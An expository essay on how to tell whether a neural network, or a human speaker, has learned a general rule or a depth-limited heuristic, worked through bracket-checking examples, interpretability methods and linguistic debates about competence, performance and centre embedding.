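# How to tell whether a neural network has learned a general procedure or a bounded heuristic

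## The question, with a worked example

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. It consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the desired outputs on the training examples, but nobody chooses the method the trained network uses to reach its answers. A network that adds correctly might carry digits the way a schoolchild does, or it might combine many partial rules that happen to give the right sum for numbers of the sizes used in training. Interpretability is the field that examines the inside of trained networks to find out how they compute their answers.

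Much of that work has difficulty telling a general procedure from a bounded heuristic. A *general procedure* is a fixed set of steps that gives the right answer for every input of a task, given enough time and memory. A *bounded heuristic* is a rule, or a collection of rules, that gives right answers only within some range of length, depth or content. Within that range the two give the same answers, so a perfect score there cannot distinguish them. This difficulty is older than neural networks. People get lost in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but linguists still credit them with a grammar that sets no limit on nesting. They do this by separating competence (the knowledge behind an ability) from performance (what someone does on a particular occasion, with limited memory and attention).

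### Three ways to check brackets

An example task is deciding whether a string of round brackets is balanced, as "(())()" is and "())(" is not. The usual method keeps a running count that starts at 0, goes up by one at each "(" and goes down by one at each ")". The string is balanced exactly when the count ends at 0 without ever dropping below 0. The string's nesting depth is the highest value the count reaches.

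Suppose training covers every string of up to 12 brackets nested at most 3 deep, and three quite different systems answer all of them correctly.

One is a stored table, which lists each training string with its answer. (There are only 8,190 strings of one to twelve brackets, and fewer that stay within depth 3, so the table is small.)

Another is a device with four states, numbered 0 to 3. A "(" moves it up one state, except in state 3, where it stays put. A ")" moves it down one state, except in state 0, where it rejects the string for good. It accepts a string if it finishes in state 0.

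The last is a noisy running counter. It holds the count as a physical quantity, such as a voltage, and each update adds a small random error with a standard deviation of, say, 0.03. The system reads the count by rounding to the nearest whole number. After 12 brackets the accumulated error has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so rounding gives the wrong count less than twice in a million readings. In practice, the counter gets the training strings right too.

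Now give all three a balanced string of depth 4, and then the same string without its last bracket:

| System | "(((())))", balanced | "(((()))", not balanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored table | no entry | no entry |
| Four-state device | rejects (wrong) | accepts (wrong) |
| Noisy counter | accepts, almost always | rejects, almost always |

The four-state device goes through states 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 on the first seven brackets. It stays in state 3 on the fourth "(", so it returns to state 0 one bracket too early. The device accepts the string if it ends there, but rejects it if the eighth bracket follows.

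Someone who knows the mechanism can predict these errors. Once a string has reached some depth d greater than 3, the device's state is d − 3 below the true count. The device therefore rejects every balanced string deeper than 3, and among unbalanced strings that deep it accepts only those that end with exactly d − 3 brackets open.

The counter, by contrast, becomes less reliable as the string gets longer, and depth has little effect. Its final count is wrong about one time in ten after 100 brackets and about six times in ten after 1,000. On a string of a million brackets that just repeats "()", the counter is useless, while the four-state device makes no mistakes. A test that varied length and kept depth low would therefore rank the bounded heuristic above the counter.

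Trained networks can also have a perfect record without having learned the intended rule. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained two recurrent networks (networks that read one symbol at a time and update an internal state) on strings of letters and brackets nested up to 11 deep. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on about 44,600 training strings. They then built finite automata, devices with a fixed list of states like the one above, to imitate each network. Every proposed automaton handled brackets correctly only up to some depth. Each counterexample raised that depth by one, and it reached 8 before the time limit.

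A finite automaton has a depth limit whatever network it was extracted from, so this doesn't prove that the networks themselves had one. In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019), automata extracted from a single bracket network recognised depth one or depth two, depending on a setting of the extraction method. The better evidence in the work of Weiss and colleagues is an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, which their search found after random sampling had failed to.

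### Few layers does not mean heuristic

Most current language models are transformers, and a few facts about them are enough here. Text enters as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or, in this task, single brackets. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed stack of *layers*. A layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions: each position takes a weighted average of what other positions hold, with weights that depend on their contents. Several attention units, called heads, do this side by side. The other part (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) treats each position separately, using many simple units called *neurons*, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a number that depends on that sum. Both parts add their results to what is already there. If h is the list at a position, then, leaving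 out some rescaling,

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

One run of the input through all the layers is a *forward pass*, which yields one output token or, in a classifier, one verdict.

A transformer has the same number of layers whether the string has 8 brackets or 800, so on a long string it has too few layers to update the count one bracket per layer in a single forward pass. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies the alternatives. It defines a shortcut as a solution that reproduces a step-by-step process on inputs of length T with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. These shortcuts, more clearly called "computational shortcuts", can be exact.

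Brackets allow one. Let "(" stand for +1 and ")" for −1, and let an attention head at each position average all the values up to that point. The average is negative exactly when the running count is negative. A later layer can check whether any position came out negative and whether the last one is zero. All positions do their averaging at once, so a few layers suffice, and the verdict agrees with the step-by-step count on every string for which the arithmetic is precise enough. (The precision does matter: with one bracket left open in n, the final average is only 1/n away from zero.)

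A *statistical shortcut* relies instead on a pattern that holds in the training data but not in the task as a whole. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made one available by training 270 small transformers on strings of up to 40 brackets in which every unbalanced string also had unequal numbers of "(" and ")". A network could thus classify every training string correctly by comparing the two totals and ignoring order. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal totals in a wrong order, such as ")(". One cluster of networks rejected these strings, as the nesting rule requires, while another accepted nearly all of them. A small third group judged them by the first bracket alone. That rule would have misjudged half of the unbalanced training strings,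 so these networks must have been doing something different on familiar inputs.

The rule a network learns depends partly on details of the data that accuracy does not reflect. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the same two rules, nesting and equal totals, and changed how much weight training gave to particular strings, especially those that were almost nested or had almost equal totals. This changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule, though both rules fit the training data perfectly.

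So a solution can use few layers without being only a heuristic, and vice versa. The four-state device, run one bracket at a time, is a bounded heuristic that uses no computational shortcut. Averaging by attention is a computational shortcut to a general procedure. The heuristic has a shortcut too. Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can exactly track a position on a line of n states that stops at both ends, which is the four-state device without its rule for rejecting strings.

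The two claims are easy to confuse because trained shortcuts often fail on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A transformer can add up the 1s in one step and then look up whether the total is odd. If training never included a total of 70, the lookup may give the wrong answer there, while a network that flips a single bit at every 1 does not have this problem. The error would come from the incomplete lookup, not from the small number of layers.

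### What a finite network can have learned

For the claim that a network "learned the algorithm" to be worth arguing about, it has to mean that a general procedure explains the answers the network gives, and that the network would keep giving right answers if it had more of whatever resource it runs out of. It can't mean that the network is right on every input, because that would be false of everything anyone has built. Every physical network has a finite number of weights, finite precision and finite running time. Laptops are finite too, and none will ever check a string of 10^100 brackets.

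The noisy counter meets both conditions. Halving the noise in each update, with no other change, makes it equally reliable on strings four times as long. Extra time or precision does not help the four-state device.

A counter that has only two bits of memory and sticks at its top value is an intermediate case. It behaves exactly as the four-state device does on every string, so no behavioural test can distinguish them, but their internal rules may differ. The two-bit counter may contain one rule, "add one to the register", in which case a wider register would give correct answers at greater depths. The four-state device may contain eight rules, one for each combination of state and bracket, in which case a fifth state would need new rules that the device doesn't contain. Whether this difference matters depends on whether memory counts as a resource or as part of the rule, and people can reasonably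 disagree about that. But a claim that a network "would do better with more resources" has no definite meaning unless it specifies the resource.

Saul Kripke raised the general problem in philosophy with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in *Rule-Following and Intentionality*. Someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise. All of the person's past answers fit both meanings. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) states that, for learning systems, any function that fits the observed examples can be a valid way of extending them.

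One natural reply is to point to what the person would say with more time and a bigger memory. The *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, in the same encyclopedia, object that the person may have no such extended dispositions, in which case there are no facts about them to be ignorant of. This objection seems less damaging for networks, because engineers can often add the extra precision or steps and run the result, although someone still has to decide what to add. Networks are worse off in another respect. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) points out that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model at test time faces only a benchmark with a fixed set of cases and judgements.

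Quus-like rules also turn up in experiments. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), machines trained on binary sums of up to ten symbols gave correct answers at those lengths but got no sum of two 100-bit numbers right. They missed 4 to 11% of the four lowest bits and 37 to 49% of the bits beyond the twentieth, where guessing would miss half. Training on up to twenty symbols nearly removed the rival rule, and the rule that remained added 100-bit numbers correctly. A perfect score is therefore stronger evidence of a general procedure when the tested range rules out more rival rules.

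### Tools for looking inside

Since behaviour alone cannot settle the matter, researchers look at the computation itself. Five terms come up constantly.

A *circuit* is the subset of a network's components that is responsible for most of its performance on a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a part of the network's computational graph, where the nodes are components or features and the edges are flows of information. In a bracket checker, the circuit might consist of one averaging attention head and a few neurons that test the sign of the average.

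A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the running count, from a network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the internal value that supposedly holds the count. A researcher runs the network on "((())", where one bracket stays open, and saves that value. The researcher then runs the network on "(())" and replaces the corresponding value with the saved one. If the network's answer changes from balanced to unbalanced, its output depends on that value.

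*Ablation* means disabling a component, for instance by fixing its output at zero or at its average, and measuring how much the network's performance drops. A large drop suggests that the component matters, but a small drop is harder to interpret because other components may compensate.

A circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the model's behaviour on a set of inputs that the circuit reproduces on its own. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers who look for the circuit behind a capability define the capability by a dataset, and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset.

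On strings of depth 3 or less, these methods do not distinguish the four-state device from the noisy counter. A probe finds a count in both, patching the count flips the verdict in both, ablating it ruins both, and a circuit for either could score 100% on faithfulness. But the two behave differently at depth 4. To find that difference, a researcher has to either work out how each one updates a count of 3 or run a deeper string.

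Researchers have not settled what would make such an explanation complete. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". According to the paper, many researchers work on the assumption that activations encode variables, that layers transform and combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can understand to some degree.

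"Algorithm" also needs a definition. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines one as a finite graph whose edges carry operations on data, and specifies when a program implements it. A complete list of a network's matrices would qualify, so "the network implements an algorithm" is trivially true. Seiller therefore singles out programs that have a succinct algorithm, one whose size is at most f(n) for a program of size n, where f grows more slowly than n. Even then, one program implements many algorithms at different levels of detail. For example, a program that finds greatest common divisors by repeated subtraction also implements the version that takes remainders, since repeated subtraction is one way to take a remainder. The question of which algorithm a network learned therefore has no single answer until someone specifies which operations count as one step.

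"Heuristic" is used just as loosely. Some interpretability researchers apply it to any simple, local, readable function that a network learns in training, such as a Boolean test, a bit of arithmetic or a lookup. Each layer can contain many of these, and later ones work on the outputs of earlier ones. By that definition the exact bracket count is also a stack of heuristics, so the term rules nothing out unless we also limit how many heuristics there are and how they combine. In a more useful sense, a *bag of heuristics* is a set of many simple rules that each favour some answers and whose contributions add up to the output. Researchers disagree about whether language models add numbers this way, and the answer depends partly on how strictly "heuristic" is defined.

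Knowing what procedure a network has learned helps predict where it will fail. If a bracket checker has been tested only to depth 3, its test score doesn't show whether it will work at depth 4. Someone who knows that the checker is a four-state device can list the strings it will get wrong, and someone who knows it is a noisy counter can work out a safe maximum length. Li and colleagues compare this to the tolerances of a well-understood instrument, which specify the conditions where it may fail. In discussing safety, Barez and colleagues note that a behavioural test can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that one is absent. They also warn that explanations of mechanisms are often incomplete, so predictions based on them can also be wrong.

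A network can get a perfect test score and still fail on easy inputs. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their search found in a few seconds that it also wrongly accepted "25.net".

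## Why linguists credit speakers with more grammar than they can use

English speakers can put one clause in the middle of another, which linguists call *centre embedding*. "The rat ran" can become "the rat the cat chased ran", and doing the same thing again gives "the rat the cat the dog bit chased ran". Most people follow the sentence with one inserted clause but get lost in the one with two. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky hold that the sentence with two inserted clauses is still grammatical, and that every English speaker knows the rules that build it.

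Linguists credit people with the grammar of sentences they can't understand because they distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about the language, from performance, how the speaker uses it. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) calls this distinction fundamental. People make false starts, lose the thread and change plans halfway through a sentence, so their speech reflects their knowledge only indirectly. Chomsky also separates *grammatical* sentences, which the rules of the language generate, from *acceptable* ones, which people find natural and understand at once without working them out on paper. One of his examples, whose subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", is grammatical but not very acceptable.

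For Chomsky, a grammar pairs each sentence with a structure but doesn't specify how a hearer finds that structure. So saying that a speaker has an unbounded grammar is a weaker claim than saying that the speaker runs a general procedure for understanding sentences.

### The argument for a grammar with no depth limit

Chomsky makes the argument briefly, and Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, make it at greater length. It runs roughly like this:

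1. The rules for placing a clause inside another clause can apply to their own results, and they have no natural stopping point.
2. Speakers fail after a few levels.
3. The failures depend on how much a person has to hold in memory. Sentences that use the same rules without loading memory cause little trouble.
4. Memory aids such as pencil and paper let people go further without learning a new rule.
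5. So the limit belongs to memory, and the grammar has none.

Chomsky argues that linguists could not account for speakers' failures by writing a stopping point into the rules of grammar, because what makes a sentence hard is its overall shape. In "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up", the difficulty comes from the long phrase between "called" and "up", and no single rule causes it. Different rules that each apply once can produce a sentence as hard as one rule applied repeatedly, so a cap on repetitions would miss many hard sentences.

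A grammar with a built-in limit is clumsy but possible. It can attach a level number to every symbol and have no rules for level 4. If fifty rules each needed versions for levels 0 to 3, there would be 200 rules, and the four versions of each would differ only in the number. The main objection to such a grammar is that it states every fact four times. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) add in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that nobody has to assume infinite capacity at the outset, because it can follow from whichever theory covers the most generalisations with the fewest independent principles. On that reading, the claim that the rules have no stopping point is a judgement about which theory of English is simplest.

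The evidence about memory comes from sentences that use the same rules in different arrangements. *The language faculty that wasn't* (Christiansen and Chater, 2015), which rejects the argument's conclusion, gives a clear pair: "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away" and "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away". Both have two relative clauses and mean about the same thing. In the first, which is easy to understand, every clause gets its verb almost immediately. In the second, which is hard, three nouns come before the first verb, and the hearer has to pair them with verbs in reverse order.

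A device with a fixed memory can process any number of clauses added at the right edge of a sentence, or of possessives stacked at the left ("John's brother's father's uncle"), but it must fail at some depth of nesting. People also have trouble with deep nesting, but so would any finite device, including one whose rules stop at depth 3. The pattern therefore cannot show whether the limit is in the memory or in the rules.

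Chomsky thinks that a relative clause inside another relative clause is harder to understand than one inside a different kind of phrase, and he notes that finite memory alone does not explain this. He suggests that hearers have a separate procedure for each kind of phrase, and that they find it difficult or impossible to start a procedure while they are already in the middle of it. If it is impossible, the hearer's machinery is not recursive, and more storage might not help. Chomsky can still count this as a matter of performance, since he never meant the grammar to be the procedure. But then we learn rather little about the machinery from the claim that the speaker has an unbounded rule.

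Miller and Chomsky consider one bounded alternative that clearly fails, a speaker who chooses each word by looking only at the previous k words. In their example, the verb "are" has to agree with its subject, "people", which comes fifteen words earlier, before a long clause about renting a house. With a vocabulary of D words, such a speaker can need up to D^k states. For 1,000 words and k = 15, that is 10^45 states, too many for anyone to learn one at a time. This rules out a stored table, but not a finite device that remembers only "plural subject, verb still to come".

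### Pencil and paper

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about memory aids, which Miller and Chomsky support with an analogy to arithmetic. Very few people can work out 4,827 × 396 in their heads, but anyone who has learned long multiplication can get 1,911,492 on paper without being taught a new rule. Someone who has memorised the times table up to 12 × 12 and knows nothing else about multiplying needs more teaching to work out 13 × 14, even with paper.

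Miller and Chomsky compare two devices. One stores the full rules of arithmetic or of a grammar but has too little working memory for larger problems. An engineer builds the other to handle exactly the problems the first can manage. The two behave identically until someone adds memory. The first then improves without further instruction, while the engineer has to redesign the second. Miller and Chomsky conclude that only the first can be a serious model of people, because people also improve when they get memory aids.

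For a large class of grammars, they also have a mechanical recipe for building such a device. Given a grammar G and a number m, the recipe produces a finite device that can find the structure G assigns to any sentence with at most m levels of *self-embedding* (a phrase inside another phrase of the same type, with words on both sides). Raising m extends the device's range without changing G, just as widening the register in a bracket counter extends the counter's range without changing the rule "add one to the register".

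Finding a string's correct structure is a stricter requirement than judging whether the string is grammatical. For example, the rules S → aS, S → Sb and S → c produce every string made of any number of a's, then one c, then any number of b's. A simple finite device can recognise all of these strings, but the rules also give each string a structure. One way of building "aacbb" wraps the c in an a and a b, then wraps the result in another a and b, and no finite device can recover structures of this kind to every depth. So a device could give the right yes-or-no answer on infinitely many strings and still not have this grammar in Miller and Chomsky's sense.

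Miller and Chomsky treat it as a known fact that people do better with pencil and paper, and cite no experiment for it at that point. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that more time and stronger motivation also help. Most people with a pencil could almost certainly work out eventually who bit whom in the sentence about the rat, but it is less clear how they would do it. A reader might underline the nouns and verbs and join them up from the middle outwards, a trick that anyone can discover on the spot. Someone who knew only the times table might likewise discover, given paper and time, that 13 × 14 is thirteen fourteens added together. If people improve in this way, they have used the paper to learn a new rule, and the improvement is not evidence about the rules they had before. The pencil-and-paper test is more convincing when the improvement comes immediately, without feedback, and on constructions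 the person has not practised.

### Yngve's depth hypothesis

A few years before *Aspects*, Victor Yngve, who was working on machine translation at MIT, proposed that part of the limit lies inside the grammar. The model in Yngve (1960), *A Model and an Hypothesis for Language Structure*, produces a sentence from left to right. It starts with a symbol for the whole sentence and replaces it with its parts. It always expands the leftmost part first and keeps the others in a temporary memory until it reaches them.

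To produce "the man saw the boy", the model replaces "sentence" with "noun phrase + verb phrase" and stores the verb phrase. It then replaces "noun phrase" with "article + noun" and stores the noun. When it produces the first "the", it has two symbols stored. The *depth* of a sentence is the largest number of symbols stored at once, which here is 2. The equation (AB + C)D = E has a depth of 7.

Psychologists had found that people can repeat back about seven unrelated items, and Yngve took this as a likely limit on the depth of spoken sentences. The limit does not apply to algebra, because people can keep track of the steps on paper. He predicted that every language would have devices for keeping most sentences within the limit, and that these devices would account for much of the grammatical complexity that otherwise seems to have no purpose.

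One such device is to relabel a symbol each time its rule applies again on the same branch. A becomes A′ and then A″, and after a few steps the language has no further symbol, so another step would be ungrammatical. Yngve sees something like this in "When very clearly projected pictures appeared, they applauded", where "very" modifies "clearly", which modifies "projected", which modifies "pictures". Each step uses a different kind of word, and eventually English has no further kind to add.

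A grammar that works by relabelling resembles the four-state bracket checker. The count is in the rules, so extra memory, such as pencil and paper, should not help the speaker, whereas Miller and Chomsky expect it to help. Yngve still distinguishes competence from performance. He separates the sentences that a grammar generates from those that a device with a given memory can produce, and he leaves open whether the grammar of English keeps strictly within that memory limit. He proposes that languages have adapted to the memories of the people who speak them.

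Miller and Chomsky reply that Yngve's measure of depth counts the wrong things. By his count, "John's brother's father's uncle" gets deeper with every possessive, yet people understand it, and left-branching constructions predominate in Japanese and Turkish. Supporting the measure would require sentences that are unintelligible purely because they branch to the left or have many branches. Miller and Chomsky say that such examples are hard to find, and that the unintelligible deep sentences all involve nesting. They also see no reason why a language should suit its speakers more than its hearers.

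This seems decisive against Yngve's particular way of counting. His most striking example is that English speakers can say "He cried because she hit him because he called her names", and so on indefinitely, but cannot put all the reasons first and start with "Because because because she wouldn't give him any candy". The impossible version is also a case of nesting, so the example fits either theory. His broader idea, that a language can adapt to what people can remember, survives in part. Miller and Chomsky expect languages to develop ways of rephrasing nested sentences, and find that they do. For example, "That the fact that he left was unfortunate is obvious" has the easier equivalent "It is obvious that it was unfortunate that he left".

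### Recursion as a learned skill with limits

A more radical view is that speakers have no unbounded rule for memory to interfere with. Christiansen (1994), in *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds*, argued against separating competence from observable performance, and suggested that recurrent neural networks, which are a kind of finite automaton, are probably powerful enough to model how people learn and process sentence structure. Christiansen and Chater later developed this position into what they call a *usage-based* account, which aims to explain the limited nesting that people can handle. They argue that people learn particular constructions from experience, generalise them to a limited extent, and rely throughout on a general ability to learn sequences. On this view, the limit is part of what people learn, and theorists add the unbounded grammar as an idealisation.

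Opponents of the idea that everyone has an unbounded grammar and a fixed biological memory limit point mainly to variation among speakers. Training improves people's understanding of relative clauses, and people with more education understand complex recursive sentences better. The same kind of nested construction is also harder for speakers of some languages than for others. English and French readers tend to overlook a missing verb in a doubly nested sentence, while German and Dutch readers usually don't. They argue that if the memory limit explained these differences, speakers of different languages would need to have different biological memories.

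Christiansen and Chater also built a working model. In *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (Christiansen and Chater, 1999), they trained a network on simple artificial languages, and its pattern of difficulty resembled that of people. It matched people on whether nested or crossed sentences are harder, and on how both compare with sentences that add clauses at the end. In a crossed sentence, as in Dutch, the first noun goes with the first verb and the second noun with the second verb. They did not give the network a grammar and then restrict its memory. Miller and Chomsky had written that a model of language users should have the same limitations as people, and by that standard the network does well.

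Still, Christiansen and Chater's argument from variation counts only against an unbounded grammar with a *fixed* memory limit. Miller and Chomsky's sketch of how a person recognises sentences also includes a component that makes a good first guess and another that takes account of context, and experience could improve both. German speakers, for example, often have to wait a long time for a verb, so they get more practice at waiting. People's mental arithmetic also varies with practice, and nobody concludes from this that they know different rules of addition.

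Trotzke and Bader, in *Against usage-based approaches to recursion*, dispute the claim that double nesting is special. German allows a speaker to move a relative clause to the end of the clause that contains it, so they could compare sentences in which both of two relative clauses were nested, only the higher one, only the lower one, or neither. They interpreted a later network of the same family, by Christiansen and MacDonald, as predicting that doubly nested sentences would have properties that the others lack. But in both a corpus of German and an experiment where people made quick judgements of grammaticality, every property of the doubly nested sentences also appeared in sentences with just one clause nested. This suggests that the difficulty comes from interrupted links between words, wherever the interruption occurs. The result does not show that speakers have a rule that would carry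 on to depth 5.

The two accounts are easier to tell apart just beyond the depth of nesting that people usually manage. If people have an unbounded rule and too little memory, reducing the load on their memory should help immediately, at depths they have never met and in every construction that uses the rule. If they have learned individual constructions and generalised a little, improvement should be uneven. Practice on doubly nested relative clauses would help with those, but less with triple nesting or other kinds of nested clause. A person who has the rule but loses track of a noun will often recover it on a second reading, whereas a person who lacks the rule should repeat the mistake even with the sentence in full view.

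The result could easily be mixed, because a learned generalisation can extend far without being unlimited. No finite set of observations could rule out a limit at, say, fifty levels, so anyone who credits a speaker with a general rule needs a reason beyond those observations.

### Memory that grows while the program stays the same

Fodor and Pylyshyn look for that ground in the design of the system. They were arguing against *connectionism*, the view that the mind's general structure is a network of simple units with weighted connections. They compare such networks with the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a fixed set of instructions and a tape to write on. An engineer can lengthen the tape without changing the instructions. In a finite automaton or a connectionist network, by contrast, adding memory means adding states or units, which alters the connections and so produces a different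 machine. They conclude that if human thought covers an unlimited range of cases given enough resources, the mind can't be a network of this kind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that no argument can settle, before the evidence is in, whether to idealise speakers as having an unlimited competence. They say the test is whether the idealisation leads to successful science. Their one methodological reason for it is that it stops a theorist from explaining an ability by storing every answer, and makes the theorist separate the method from the resources a person can give it at the moment. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, had rejected the idealisation, pointing to how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that people with an unlimited competence but scarce resources would have exactly this difficulty.

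Fodor and Pylyshyn's test works well for machines with a separate tape. Like neural networks, brains have no tape that anyone can lengthen, so people use paper for extra memory. A network with fixed weights could also read from and write to an outside store, which would let its memory grow while its program stayed the same. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it can consult the values it computed at earlier positions, so its storage grows with the text. Whether it passes the test therefore depends on whether the task exhausts its layers or its storage.

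Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, keeps the idea of competence but gives it a different basis. He describes networks in which many units work in parallel to satisfy soft numerical constraints. At a higher level of description, such a network can appear to follow rules step by step. Hard rules can then describe its competence, though its actual behaviour will typically depart from them. In Miller and Chomsky's picture, by contrast, the device stores the exact rules but lacks the memory to apply them. If Smolensky is right about some system, more memory need not bring its behaviour any closer to the exact rules.

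### One hundred axioms or twenty-one

General rules can matter even in a language with only 100 sentences. The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined one with ten names and ten predicates, in which every sentence combines one name with one predicate. A theory of what the sentences mean could have 100 axioms, one for each sentence, or twenty axioms, one for each word, plus a rule for combining them. Both theories give the same meaning for each sentence. Evans, and later Martin Davies, argued that there could still be a fact about which theory a speaker tacitly knows.

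They looked at what causes the speaker's abilities. Suppose a learner hears one name with all ten predicates, and one predicate with all ten names. That makes 19 sentences, which between them contain every word. A speaker who knows the words and a rule for combining them should understand the other 81 sentences without having heard them, whereas a speaker who knows only whole sentences has to learn each one separately. Injuries can provide similar evidence. If someone stops understanding one name after an injury, and loses all ten sentences containing it but no others, then those ten probably depended on a common cause. In Davies's version, wherever the theory derives several results from one axiom, a single state of the speaker should help to explain all the corresponding abilities.

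Damaging individual rules helps to distinguish the two-bit bracket counter from the four-state device, which behaviour alone cannot do. Damage to the counter's single rule for adding one would make the count wrong at every level, whereas damage to one of the four-state device's eight rules would cause errors only in the state that rule applies to. This test does not require building a larger version of either device. The corresponding question for a speaker or a network is whether the same internal cause handles clauses at both the first and second levels of nesting.

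A common cause can mislead. Someone who had learned all 100 sentences by heart would still lose ten at once if they could no longer hear one of the ten names. A researcher therefore has to show that the common cause combines the words and doesn't merely deliver one of them. Even then, a mechanism that handles levels 1 to 3 may not handle level 4.

### Plus, quus and the idealised speaker

A grammar that matches English for three levels of embedding and then stops is like Kripke's "quus", a function that matches addition only for small numbers. A sceptic can always find such a grammar that fits everything a person has ever said. More data would not help, because the sceptic could choose a grammar that departs from English at a deeper level.

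The usual reply appeals to what the person would answer with unlimited time and memory. Kripke objects that this is circular. Nobody knows what a person would do with a brain large enough to hold two astronomically long numbers. They might go mad or start following a different rule. We could exclude these possibilities by stipulating that they would keep following their current rule, but the original question was which rule that is.

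Mistakes cause more trouble for the view that a person's dispositions fix what they mean by "plus". Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong sums, so on this view they mean some other function and get it right every time. To avoid that conclusion, the theorist needs an independent way to decide which answers are mistakes. Linguists need one too whenever they attribute a failure to performance. If they could explain every failure that way, no evidence would count against an unbounded grammar. Miller and Chomsky's version of the distinction between competence and performance partly avoids this problem, because it attributes failures to a shortage of a particular resource and predicts that supplying more of it will help.

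Jerry Fodor later compared the idealised speaker with an ideal gas. The ideal gas law treats molecules as though they had no size. Physicists can't say everything that would be true in a world with such molecules, but they accept the law because it helps to explain how real gases behave. By the same reasoning, a linguist may accept an unbounded grammar if it helps to explain what real speakers do, without having to describe the life of a speaker with infinite memory. This seems a fair answer to the worry about enlarged brains. It doesn't rule out every rival rule, since one that departs from addition only above 10^100 would explain people's actual sums equally well. The only objection to that rule is its pointless extra clause, so the choice again depends on simplicity.

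Kripke also argues that the physical behaviour of a machine such as a calculator does not determine which function it computes, because the machine is finite and can break down. In practice, people decide which function it is by asking what the designer intended. This helps less with a trained network, since nobody chose its method.

### Competence and performance in language models

The distinction between competence and performance came up again when Steven Piantadosi argued that language models such as GPT-3 are serious theories of human linguistic cognition, better than those of Chomsky's school. *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) objects, among other things, that the distinction applies to people but not to language models. People who misread a nested sentence still know how nesting works, and often get it right with more time or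 a second reading. When a language model misreads one, Katzir says, its knowledge is at fault, and extra time or memory can't help.

Katzir illustrates this with GPT-3.5 and the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". When asked what the mouse and the cat did, the model replied that the sentence was grammatical but nonsensical and that its meaning was ambiguous. Katzir told it to think a bit longer, and it gave the same answer. GPT-4 could not serve as an illustration because it generally seemed to analyse such sentences correctly. Katzir offers these exchanges as illustrations and does not rest his argument on them.

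The general point needs more support than they give it. When GPT-3.5 was told to think longer, it did no more work on the sentence and went straight to the conclusion without pairing the nouns and verbs. Letting a model write out intermediate steps and read them back, with its weights unchanged, is closer to giving a person pencil and paper, and experiments can test whether it helps. A machine's errors also don't always reveal a faulty rule. A noisy counter that miscounts a long string of brackets has the right rule but too little precision. Some of a language model's errors could have the same cause, and others could come from a rule that stops at depth 2.

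Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that it may be premature to use the distinction to dismiss language models. He thinks experiments that control what a model learns from, and that intervene on its internal workings, could help test hypotheses about competence. Suppose a model whose internal values researchers can inspect gave the same wrong answer about the mouse and the cat. Researchers could look for a value that marks the cat as the one who taught, and check whether changing it changes how the model handles related questions. If they found such a value, the model would have worked out the structure but failed to use it in its answer. If careful searches found no such value, and writing out steps did not help either, Katzir's diagnosis would look right for that model and that sentence.

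## Experiments on how people process nested sentences

Writers seldom nest two clauses in the middle of a sentence, and speakers hardly ever do. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 real examples from English, Finnish, French, German, Latin, Swedish and Danish. The deepest, all from writing, had three clauses nested inside the main one. Karlsson found no real sentence like "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", where the rat is the object of "killed" and the cat is the object of "chased". Many experiments use this type of sentence, which their participants have probably never encountered before.

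Karlsson traces multiple centre embedding to written prose in the tradition of Aristotle, Cicero and Livy. Writers nest clauses more deeply than speakers, as we would expect if people have one rule and paper extends their memory. But writers could also have learned deep nesting from one another as a style.

The counts don't establish a maximum depth. The encyclopedia article *Center embedding* reports thirteen triple embeddings in Karlsson's collection, which makes them eight or nine times rarer than double ones. If quadruple embeddings were rarer again by the same factor, we would expect one or two in a collection of this size, and about one such collection in five would contain none by chance.

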